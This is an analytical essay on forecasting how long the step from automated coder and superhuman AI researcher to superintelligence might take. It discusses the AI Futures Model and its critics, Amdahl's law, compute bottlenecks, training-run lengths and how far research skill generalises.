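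The authors don't simply adopt the model's output. Lifland's adjusted forecast for the step from AC to superintelligence is considerably faster:

| From AC to superintelligence | Model with Lifland's settings | Lifland's own forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of under 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| Chance of under 3 years | 43% | 60% |
| Median | 5 years | 2 years |

The model's median comes from Kwa's summary, which also gives Kokotajlo's adjusted median as 1.5 years. Lifland made his forecast faster than the model's mainly because the model leaves out automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. These take longer to speed up than software, but he thinks they might matter within even a year. They would help most in runs where software progress alone had stalled. He also expects companies with vast amounts of AI labor to switch to research that needs fewer experiments.

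Those reasons are sensible, but they cut the median from five years to two, a larger change than the increase from one year to two since *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo wrote that he trusts the model less on takeoff speed than on dates. He also thought that disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more at this stage than evidence about any of the inputs.

Lifland's two-year median comes from his AXRP interview, where he put his 80th percentile at ten years or perhaps a bit more. AXRP released the episode in August 2026, but he must have recorded it months earlier, because he mentions Claude Opus 4.6 as a recent release and gives 2032 as his median date for the automated coder. He had moved that median to mid-2030 by the start of April.

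### Why median dates exaggerate the gap

In the same interview, Lifland gave median dates of about 2032 for the automated coder, 2035 for AI that matches top experts at virtually everything (TED-AI), and 2036 for superintelligence. Although the last two dates are three and four years after the first, his median estimates of the time from the automated coder were only about 1.25 years to TED-AI and two years to superintelligence.

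The cause is the same as in the 2025 forecast. The median total there was longer than the sum of the steps' medians because a long delay in either step is enough to make superintelligence late.

The effect depends on the two steps being at least partly independent. Suppose there are three equally likely cases: the automated coder arrives in 2028 and superintelligence one year later, or in 2030 and two years later, or in 2036 and six years later. Superintelligence would arrive in 2029, 2032 or 2042, and subtracting the median arrival dates, 2030 from 2032, would correctly give the median gap of two years. The AI Futures Model links early arrival with fast takeoff, but less tightly than in this example.

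### METR's objection

In February 2026 Kwa published a model with 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. He built it partly because a single parameter could move the AI Futures Model's date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. This parameter sets whether each doubling of time horizon is easier or harder than the last. Kwa thinks time horizon is too poorly defined for anyone to estimate this parameter precisely.

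This is a strong objection to the dates, but it mostly doesn't affect the gap, because time horizon no longer directly affects the results once the model reaches the automated coder (AC). Kwa writes in the summary that the time from AC to superintelligence is very sensitive to how quickly taste improves. Kwa also lists other inputs that could make this step longer than six and a half years, such as the difference between median and top researchers and the slowdown from having less compute for experiments.

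The arrival date can still affect the gap indirectly. In the model, settings that produce an automated coder early also tend to produce a fast takeoff. Among the runs that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% have a lower b than *AI 2027*, about twice the share among all runs. Lifland also expects compute growth to slow a lot in the 2030s, so a company that automated coding late would gain less from new chips.

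Kokotajlo isn't sure that the late arrival of an automated coder means a slow takeoff. By then, he argues, companies would have accumulated vast amounts of compute, and the first methods to reach full automation might be inefficient, with plenty of room for improvement. He made a similar point about pauses in a July 2026 interview presented by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). If companies stopped just short of recursive self-improvement and resumed years later, they might have ten or a hundred times as much compute, and everything would go faster. If he is right, an automated coder in 2049 could lead to a shorter gap before superintelligence than one in 2028.

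Kwa's model can't settle this, because he built it to forecast when AI automates research and left out research taste. In his equation, software efficiency S grows at the rate:

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

L is human labor, C is compute and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. The exponents α and ζ set how much labor and compute contribute, and β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find. People do only the tasks that AI can't, so at 99% automation they can put 100 times as much labor into each one. Kwa's range for α is roughly 0.1 to 0.35, so this much automation makes research only about 1.6 to 5 times as fast with the same compute.

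Kwa's median date for 99% automation is still 2032. In most of his simulations, research output is 300 to 3,000 times as high by 2035, partly because compute keeps growing. He notes that takeoff could be faster than his model suggests if superhuman taste makes research far more efficient. His results therefore support the idea that very capable AI could arrive without an explosion driven by taste, but he does not estimate the time from a SAR to superintelligence.

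### What changed in 2026

The first update, in April 2026, moved the dates earlier but barely changed the gap between milestones. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The AI Futures Project reports that the medians for TED-AI also moved earlier by about a year and a half.

The reasons for the revision all concerned coding. Kokotajlo and Lifland concluded from new METR data that time horizons were doubling every 4 or 4.5 months, not every 5.5 as they had assumed. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he cut the time horizon he requires of an automated coder from three years to one. He made only minor changes to his takeoff settings, which made his predicted takeoff slightly faster.

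The August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, did change the estimate of the gap. Simulating the leading model's training run made takeoff somewhat slower.

A second change pushes the other way. A forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research persuaded Lifland that AI's taste is improving faster than he had thought. He raised his setting for the speed of improvement from 2.1 to 2.3, and his estimate of how much better a top researcher's taste is than a median one's from 3.7 times to 4. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also gives the other authors' settings, and the formula for b shows roughly what they imply. M rises in proportion to the speed of improvement and to the logarithm of the difference between researchers, so if β stays at 0.315:

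| Settings | Speed of improvement | Top researcher compared with median | Approximate b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, before August | 2.1 | 3.7 times | 1.2 |
| Lifland, August | 2.3 | 4 times | 1.07 |
| Halstead, August | 2.69 | 4.35 times | 0.92 |
| Kokotajlo, August | 3 | 4 times | 0.89 |

By this calculation, which is not in the update, improving taste alone is enough to accelerate progress under two of the three authors' central settings, and Lifland's settings are close to the dividing line. The authors disagree about b because they disagree about how fast AI's taste improves. In P-Zero's preliminary results, Claude Opus 5 matches human experts on research-taste tasks with checkable answers. This is more direct evidence than comparisons with other fields, but many of the most important research choices are hard to check.

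The authors still adjust the results by hand. Halstead thinks the model overstates the chance of a very long takeoff because it leaves out automated chip production. In each run, he therefore caps the time from AC to TED-AI at two, five or ten years, or leaves it uncapped, each option being equally likely. He also gives a 25% chance that some unknown bottleneck makes this step take at least six months. The team had until recently overlooked one such bottleneck, the time needed to retrain models with new algorithms.

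The August update also partly addresses METR's objection by adding two other ways to estimate when the automated coder will arrive, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one based on AI companies' revenue. Both give dates close to the one from time horizons. The authors also clarified that their forecast assumes AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so a deliberate slowdown would lengthen their gap. As of late November 2026, this was their latest timelines update.

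None of these versions forecasts how many successor systems would be built during the gap. In the July interview, Kokotajlo said there might be several paradigm shifts on the way to superintelligence, with several training runs within each, which suggests there could be more than the two successors in *AI 2027*. But he was counting from July 2026, and his median for full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, so some of those runs would come before the gap begins.

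## Could limits on experiments and computing power stretch the gap?

*AI 2027* forecasts that superintelligence will follow a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) within months. It gets this figure by dividing the 114 years that humans alone would need by speedups that rise from 25 to 2,000 times. Speedups that large are possible only if almost no part of AI research has to run at its old pace. Some critics expect a few tasks that are hard to automate to slow down the rest. Others think AI could do every task well and still have to wait for chips.

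### The slowest step

Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the overall speedup when only part of a job gets faster. If a share p of the work runs s times as fast and the rest doesn't change, then:

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose 10% of research time stays the same. Making the other 90% ten times as fast gives an overall speedup of 5.3, and making it 100 times as fast gives 9.2. Even if that 90% took no time, research as a whole would be only ten times as fast. An uplift of 25 is possible only if at most 4% of the work stays at its old pace. For an uplift of 2,000, the limit is 0.05%, or about one hour in a year of full-time work.

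Steve Newman raised this objection in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*. He pointed out that AI research also includes cleaning data, designing evaluations, managing training runs and testing for safety. In the discussion below the essay, he imagined 200 such activities, each at least 0.1% of the work. If AI is far better than people at most of them but is no real help with ten, those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so research can't go more than 100 times faster.

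*AI 2027* had already answered part of this. Amdahl's law assumes that the amount of work stays the same, but a researcher who chooses better experiments needs fewer of them. Progress could therefore more than double even if running experiments took up half of researchers' time and got no faster. Newman agreed that good choices can make up for some slow steps, but doubted they could make up for all of them.

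Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that a SAR by definition has no such weak spots, because it matches the best human researchers across the whole job. Under the April 2025 definition, it also works 30 times as fast. Even if it barely matched people at Newman's ten activities, it would finish them in a thirtieth of the time, which would raise the cap from 100 to 3,000. Greenblatt added that the human-only times already include the obstacles people would run into, so dividing those times by the uplift still accounts for them.

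Newman conceded that his argument had mostly depended on a misunderstanding of the milestones. What remained of his objection was about the step from superhuman coder to SAR, when AI still lacks some skills. His critique is therefore a better reason to expect the SAR late than to expect slow progress after it. (The reply is a little weaker under the December 2025 definition, which doesn't require a SAR to work faster than a person.)

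The share of tasks that only people can do should also shrink as AI improves. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this share as falling by μ% with each 1% improvement in AI technology. If μ is 1, doubling the technology halves the share and doubles Amdahl's cap. But the model leaves out the compute that experiments need, which Greenblatt thought was the real question. He argued that if mathematics needs no compute, a billion fast copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians would speed it up more than a thousandfold, whereas AI researchers have to test their ideas on chips. Still, he thought much better taste and flawless code could make a fixed supply of compute over 100 times as useful. On balance, he expected a somewhat slower takeoff than the one in *AI 2027*, with a substantial chance of a much slower one.

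### Trading researchers for experiments

How far extra researchers can make up for scarce compute depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. If researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company minimizing costs will use σ% more compute per researcher. When σ is above 1, researchers and compute are substitutes, and enough good researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed supply of chips caps the pace of research.

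Suppose that compute is fixed, that labor and compute matter equally at the start, and that research labor then grows by a factor of L:

research speed = ((1 + L^ρ) / 2)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labor (L) grows, and the speed approaches a cap of 2^(−1/ρ). Davidson discusses this formula in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* With ρ at −0.2, even an unlimited supply of AI researchers, however capable, would speed up software progress only about 30 times.

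The table shows the formula's results for three caps. If a company had 30 copies of each researcher, all working 30 times as fast, it would have 900 times as much labor.

| Cap on speed | σ | Labor needed to double the speed | Speed with 900 times the labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.61 | 7.1 times | 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 4.8 times | 6.7 |
| 30 | 0.83 | 4.5 times | 10 |
| None | 1 | 4 times | 30 |

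Small differences in σ lead to very different caps, so a useful estimate would have to be precise. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. For each of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, they estimated the number of employees, average pay, the rental price of chips and the compute used for research. They measured how compute per employee changed as pay rose relative to the price of compute.

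Compute became much cheaper relative to staff, and the companies bought so much more of it per employee that σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor, was 2.58. By this estimate, labor can replace compute.

But researchers may need to test ideas on models nearly as large as the company's best. Those models keep growing, so each experiment gets more expensive even as chips get cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments of this size instead of raw compute, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, hiring more researchers without running more large experiments would not speed up research.

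The second estimate rests on especially weak data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of large experiments a company can run constant over time, and they warn that it could make the estimate badly wrong. The first estimate is also sensitive to their choices, dropping to 1.49 with data from 2020 onward and to 0.89 with a different way of calculating the price of compute. A σ of 0.89 is below the dividing line, but in the formula above it gives a cap of about 300, which would barely matter for the early part of a takeoff.

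Whitfill and Wu's results also provide little evidence about how well researchers would cope with full automation, which would suddenly give each of them far less compute. Compute per employee rose during the period studied, so better data from the same years wouldn't fix this problem.

Eth and Davidson are optimistic partly because better algorithms have historically let experiments and training runs use less computing power. A company could then run more experiments each month on the same chips. This helps if the experiments can stay the same size, but not in Whitfill and Wu's second model, where experiments have to keep pace with the company's best model, and the same algorithms make that model more capable too.

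Greenblatt and Lifland's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* describes an imaginary AI company with the same total compute as today's but far fewer researchers and much less time to think. Anyone who expects that company to make much less progress should also expect a company with many more, faster researchers to make much more. This is a good argument against the view that only compute matters. It doesn't show how large the gain would be, since losing most of a research staff could slow progress far more than multiplying the staff would speed it up.

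In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI conclude that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realize, and that experiments are the best way to improve it. For example, a company could give similar teams very different amounts of compute and compare what they discover. Cutting some teams to a thirtieth of their usual compute would imitate one effect of automation, but it couldn't show how superhuman AI researchers would use the remaining compute.

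### Ideas that only work at scale

Extra experiments would help less if the benefits of the most valuable ideas appear only in very large models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that many past gains were of this kind. They were trying to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms made language models about 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023.

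One study took improvements out of a small Transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute the model then needed to perform equally well. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together they reduced it by less than a factor of ten, partly because the gains overlapped.

Gundlach and colleagues then compared Transformers of different sizes with LSTMs, which many earlier language models used, and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. When they extended this trend to the scale of 2023 models, two changes accounted for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. One was the switch to Transformers, and the other was a better rule for dividing compute between a larger network and more training text.

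If future progress works the same way, automated researchers with a fixed supply of chips could quickly find thousands of small improvements and still miss the next Transformer. They might even invent it and see little benefit. Cunningham and colleagues write the extreme case as:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If both are 10, capability is 100. Making the algorithms 100 times better leaves capability at 100 until the company can afford a larger training run. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a 70-fold increase like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 takes three years, regardless of how capable the researchers are.

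That extreme case goes well beyond the evidence. The largest models in these experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 are long extrapolations. The experiments also mostly covered network design, not the reinforcement learning behind many recent gains.

### What AI companies see now

Companies have only partly automated their research so far, and they disagree about how much automation has helped. In October 2026, Google DeepMind found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI already wrote most of its production code. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) adds that some parts of the research are becoming automated but people remain involved. Amdahl's law would predict this result while people still do the slow parts.

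Yet in an interview published on November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) describes this as AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors. His statement may be compatible with the October finding, since AI could contribute a great deal while research gets harder, leaving the overall pace about the same. His remark also includes no figure to compare with that finding.

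The evidence for acceleration is stronger at Anthropic. METR staff worked there for eleven weeks and concluded that, at least on well-specified tasks, the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check that finding properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's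 *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson argues that if extra labor has already doubled the pace of progress, compute can't be as tight a bottleneck as some economists have claimed. But he thinks compute could still become one later, and that progress might depend on algorithms that need larger training runs. He also expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast, even if that progress never speeds up further progress.

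His argument assumes that only labor growth sped up, which Karthik Tadepalli disputes in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in *training* compute did not explain the acceleration, but experiments use compute too. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would have a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments. In the formula he uses, progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. Labor alone would have to grow about 3.5-fold to double progress, but if compute doubles too, labor only has to double. Allowing for the extra compute, he attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. If he is right, the doubling is much weaker evidence that researchers can do without extra chips.

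METR's tests of public models are inconclusive. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. *METR Time Horizons* had reported the same rate early in 2026, so growth had not sped up since then. Automated research also doesn't explain all of the speed. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that several measures of capability began to rise faster around the release of the first reasoning models in 2024, well before AI could do much research.

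Time horizons also mostly measure work with checkable answers. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Designing an evaluation takes something like research taste, the skill that matters most if compute is scarce.

Even a perfect measurement of today's speedup would tell us little about the cap. In the table of caps, doubling the pace of research takes 4.8 times as much labor if the cap is 10, and 4 times as much if there is no cap. Nobody can measure research labor accurately enough to distinguish those cases. With 900 times as much labor, the pace of research in the two cases differs by more than a factor of four. If AI has doubled Anthropic's pace with no help from extra compute, the cap must be above 2, but it could be 3.

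### What a cap would do to the gap

With the rising uplifts in *AI 2027*, the 114 years of human-only research take about five and a half months. If the uplift instead reached a cap as soon as the SAR arrived and stayed there, the gap with fixed chips would be 114 years divided by the cap.

Chips would not stay fixed for that long, however. If compute is the only thing holding research back, doubling it doubles the pace. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that companies have roughly tripled their compute for experiments every year. If that continued, the gap would be:

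years = ln(1 + 114 × ln 3 / cap) / ln 3

| Cap on uplift | Gap with fixed chips | Gap if experiment compute triples every year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 38 years | 3.4 years |
| 10 | 11.4 years | 2.4 years |
| 30 | 3.8 years | 1.5 years |

A cap of any of these sizes makes the gap several times longer than in *AI 2027*, but growth in compute keeps it to a few years. That growth also makes the exact cap much less important, since a tenfold difference in the cap changes the gap by only a little more than a factor of two. Growth in compute would shorten the gap less if useful experiments have to get larger along with the company's best models. If experiments grew as fast as the supply of compute, the company could never run more of them at once, and the gap would be as long as with a fixed number of chips.

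## How many training runs fit into the gap?

Researchers have to wait for each new system to be trained as well as for experiments, and a large training run takes months. A forecast of the gap in months therefore isn't enough to determine how many successors a company could build, which also depends on how long its runs last and how often it starts again from scratch.

### What a new system needs

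Before the main training run, companies experiment at various scales, generate synthetic data and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that the run behind a named model uses less than half of the compute used for research and development.

*Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs & Pre-training Timelines* (Shankar, 2026) divides training into three stages. In pretraining, a new network learns to predict a massive amount of general text. A middle stage adds specialized, higher-quality material. Post-training turns this base model into an assistant and improves its reasoning and tool use, largely through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that worked.

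Jozefiak's *How Stale Is Your AI?* lists models' training-data cutoffs and release dates. The interval between them was about two months for Claude Opus 5 and about five for GPT-5.6 Sol, which gives a rough idea of how long the later steps take, ending with testing. Companies can overlap some of this work by designing one system while they train another, but that doesn't shorten a pretraining run.

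### How long a run lasts

GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days to train, according to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025). The LessWrong user gw cites outside estimates of three to four months for the largest runs (*gw's Shortform*, 2026). Epoch AI found that training time across 38 leading language models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020.

That growth should stop at some point, because a company that starts later can use better chips and better algorithms. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, worked out the best compromise for a company with a fixed budget and a deadline. If chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate of g a year, a run that starts L years before the deadline gets:

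effective compute ∝ L × e^(−gL)

Among training runs that finish on the same date, a longer run has more time but starts with worse methods. The product of a run's length, L, and its efficiency at the start is largest when L = 1/g, where g is the continuous annual growth rate of efficiency. Epoch AI now assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and that computing power per dollar improves 1.35-fold, which makes g about 1.4 and the longest worthwhile run about 8.6 months. It expects leading runs to reach that length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

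Faster research shortens the optimal length of a training run. If AI made algorithms improve ten times as fast, the same formula would give about a month. At 25 times as fast, the speedup *AI 2027* assumes for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), it would give 13 days.

Companies may not follow the formula, though. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* found that the data did not support Sevilla and colleagues' underlying model, although past runs fit all but the shortest of the limits they calculated. The formula gives a reason to expect shorter runs but is less useful for predicting their length.

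No physical limit requires a training run to take three months. Lee calculated that one Microsoft data center could do 23 training runs of GPT-4's size each month in late 2025, or about one every 32 hours. Leading runs take months because companies use their extra chips to train better models instead of finishing sooner.

### What retraining does to the feedback loop

If software progress speeds up enormously but each new system still takes three months to train, improvements might arrive too late to help with the next ones. In a rough research note for Forethought, *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson concluded that retraining would slow the acceleration but not stop it.

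His argument depends on how a company chooses to use each efficiency gain. Suppose a new algorithm halves the compute needed to train a given model. The company can use the same compute as before to train a smarter model, or it can train one as smart as the original in half the time, provided it can spread the work over enough chips.

Davidson's median estimate is that software has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. (In Eth and Davidson's terms, that corresponds to an r of 1.25.) With retraining, the company needs a sixth doubling, which it spends entirely on halving the length of its runs. In general, if N doublings were enough before:

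doublings needed with retraining = N + 1

The pace of progress then takes (N + 1)/N times as long to double. This is 20% longer when N is 5 and twice as long when N is 1, so retraining matters most in the fastest scenarios.

This calculation assumes that runs have been getting shorter all along. Davidson also built a simple simulation of a more sudden case, in which the first AI to automate all AI research has just finished a 100-day training run. The company then splits the compute from that run equally between finding better algorithms and training the AI further. In the version without retraining, every improvement takes effect immediately and all the compute goes to research. The table shows how many months pass before software improvement becomes infinite, which stands in for reaching whatever limit exists.

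| Doublings needed to double the pace (N) | No retraining | First run took 30 days | First run took 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

The delay is much larger here because new training takes a while to outweigh the original 100 days of training. In Davidson's detailed N = 3 example, the AI's total effective training compute is only 2.5 times its starting level after 100 days, and 13 times after 200. He concludes that an explosion in under ten months is unlikely unless runs have already shortened to about a month or companies can get large gains without retraining, through better post-training or more efficient ways of running the model. The simulation leaves out those gains, so it probably overstates the delay.

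*AI 2027* allows only four months from the SAR to superintelligence. If a training run takes 100 days, the transition takes slightly longer than that even under Davidson's most extreme settings, so the scenario works only if training runs are shorter or can be avoided.

### Fresh systems and updated versions

The table below counts how many successors fit into three gaps. Nine months is the time from superhuman coder to superintelligence in *AI 2027*. Two years is Lifland's median from automated coder (AC) to superintelligence, and ten years is roughly his 80th percentile.

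| Gap | Fresh systems, 1-month runs | Fresh systems, 3-month runs | Fresh systems, 6-month runs | Named versions at GPT-5's pace | Daily updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 9 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 270 |
| 2 years | 24 | 8 | 4 | 13 | 730 |
| 10 years | 120 | 40 | 20 | 65 | 3,650 |

The figures for fresh systems are maximums. They assume a company starts each pretraining run on the day the last one ends and does everything else in parallel. If it spent two months on post-training and testing before starting again, three-month runs would give 1, 4 and 24 systems. A run already under way when the gap begins could add one more. A company could also train several systems side by side, but it couldn't apply the lessons from one to the others.

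The count of named versions is based on OpenAI's recent releases. Epoch AI lists six successors to GPT-5 in the eleven months to July 2026, ending with GPT-5.6. Most of them did not need a new base model. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* implies that OpenAI went 14 months between fully retrained base models. OpenAI released GPT-5 and the next four versions in that time.

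A short gap therefore leaves time for only a few newly trained systems but many updated versions. Two people who agree that superintelligence will come nine months after a superhuman coder could still disagree about whether that gap spans one generation or hundreds.

Model names don't reliably show how much larger each generation is than the last. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that each GPT model before GPT-5 was roughly a hundred times larger than its predecessor, but that GPT-5 broke this pattern.

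### How far an existing model can go

Updated versions are not necessarily small steps. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, with about the same pretraining loss. Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

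Cunningham and colleagues estimated that 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index correspond to a 2.7-fold increase in effective compute. If that holds here, the 22-point gain was equivalent to a roughly 30-fold increase. On a logarithmic scale, that is about four fifths of the 70-fold rise in training compute from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so by this measure OpenAI gained the equivalent of most of a model generation without a noticeably better base model.

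The AI Futures Project relies on the same possibility in *AI 2027*. OpenBrain stops launching giant training runs in June 2027 because compute has become its bottleneck, and it uses its chips for near-continuous reinforcement learning instead.

In the scenario, OpenBrain improves its models mainly through iterated distillation and amplification. Many copies of a model work on a problem for a long time, and OpenBrain trains the model to reach their best answers quickly. It then repeats the process with the resulting smarter model. Companies have used early versions of this method on mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers. The scenario assumes that by 2027 AI can also judge less clear-cut work well enough to make the method useful for many other tasks.

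This explains how Agent-4 can follow Agent-3 with the same pretraining setup, but it explains Agent-5 less well, because Agent-5 has a significantly different architecture and arguably belongs to a new paradigm. A network with a new architecture usually can't take over the old one's learned weights, so Agent-5 probably needs a fresh run. A three-week run, like the one for Agent-4's architecture, would fit into the two months between Agent-4 and Agent-5, but a three-month run would not.

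### More generations or larger jumps?

Faster research could produce more systems or make each system a bigger improvement on the last. Suppose software efficiency rises tenfold a year, the number of chips stays fixed, and each run uses the best algorithms available when it starts. With three-month runs, each system has about 1.8 times (10^(1/4)) the effective compute of the one before.

If research becomes ten times as fast but runs still take three months, each system has about 300 times the effective compute of the last. If the company instead cuts its runs to nine days, it builds ten times as many systems, and each jump is again only 1.8-fold. Each run then gets a tenth of the compute, but software progress at the new pace makes up that loss in about five weeks.

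Davidson's gradual case is at the second extreme, because run length halves whenever the pace doubles. Competition also favors shorter runs, if Sevilla and colleagues are right that a company with long runs falls behind rivals that start later. Under their formula, chips and algorithms improve about 2.7-fold during a run of the best length, no matter how fast progress is. A 70-fold jump would then take a little over four runs.

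But other steps may be harder to shorten. If people insist on two months of testing for every system, faster research will mostly make the jumps between systems larger. Continuous training avoids that wait only if the company also tests each version less thoroughly before using it.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's base models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. gw argues that ordinary causes can explain much of this. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, so GPT-5.5 combined two years of research in one new base model. gw estimates that the next big base model followed five or six months later, so OpenAI's improvements became both larger and more frequent.

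If gw is right, a long wait between base models can make the next jump larger, which complicates deliberate delays. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed its next pretraining run from November to January. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the delay was meant to improve security and alignment, and that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects that included alignment.

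In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), discusses a related proposal from OpenAI's Pachocki. Companies would agree not to push pretraining loss below certain limits until they could understand and monitor their systems well enough. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning. According to Lorica, Anthropic also warns that companies held at such a limit would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, and could use the time to find better training methods. There would be fewer newly pretrained models, but existing models could keep improving, and the next new one could be a larger advance.

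## Does superhuman AI research lead quickly to AI that is superhuman at everything?

Most forecasts of the gap track how good AI is at AI research, because that skill speeds up work on the next system. Superintelligence (ASI) is a much broader milestone. A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) could be a mediocre doctor or a poor negotiator, and to reach ASI it would have to become far better than people at medicine, negotiation and everything else. Forecasters who expect a short gap think this last step is small. Some critics think progress would slow at this step, while others expect AI to learn most other jobs before it can take over research.

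*AI 2027* forecasts a quick spread from AI research to all other cognitive work. Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation gives a median of about two months for the whole step from SIAR to ASI, with an 80% range from about four days to more than a century. The spread takes only two or three weeks of the median two months, by the same short calculation as for the other steps. That calculation is not in the forecast.

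### Why the other skills might follow quickly

Kokotajlo and Lifland expect an AI that is very good at AI research to have many skills that transfer to other fields, especially if the company trains it in environments designed to teach general skills. Lifland similarly told Steve Newman, as reported in Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, that an AI has to learn fuzzy kinds of judgment to handle large coding projects, such as how to approach a project and when to give up on an idea. He thinks it could then use that judgment in other jobs that current models struggle with.

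A superhuman AI researcher could build training exercises for skills that don't transfer from AI research. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest some exercises for research itself, such as having an AI predict an experiment's result before the experiment runs, or training it on data that stops six months ago and asking it to pick out the most promising breakthroughs since then. Records from other fields would allow similar exercises, such as predicting how well a product sold. Kokotajlo and Lifland admit that reliable answers to grade against are hard to get for research tasks. But they point out that some coding tasks have the same problem, such as writing code that faithfully does what a scientist intended. A company with a superhuman coder, they argue, would already have found a way to train for those.

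Automated AI researchers might also discover how to make AI learn from fewer examples. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 forecast, Kokotajlo named data efficiency and continual learning (learning on the job) as the two most plausible limitations of current AI. He wasn't sure that AI needs either of them to automate its own research, because it might compensate by learning from all its deployed copies at once. He expected breakthroughs on both soon after research sped up. The first superhuman AI researcher (SAR) could then learn slowly outside its own field, while its successors learned new fields quickly.

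The definition of superintelligence also makes the step easier. The AI Futures Project's test gives the AI three months to prepare, so it doesn't need to know every job in advance. The test covers remote work, and an AI would pass if it could learn to manage a company far better than any person, even if no company let it try.

### Learning without the outside world

Newman doubts that AI's uneven abilities will even out easily. When he wrote, soon after *AI 2027* appeared, models had long surpassed the average radiologist on a range of image-analysis tasks but still weren't ready to do a radiologist's job. If judgment learned from coding doesn't carry over to other work, companies will need longer to automate AI research, and may then need more time to make the AI good at other things.

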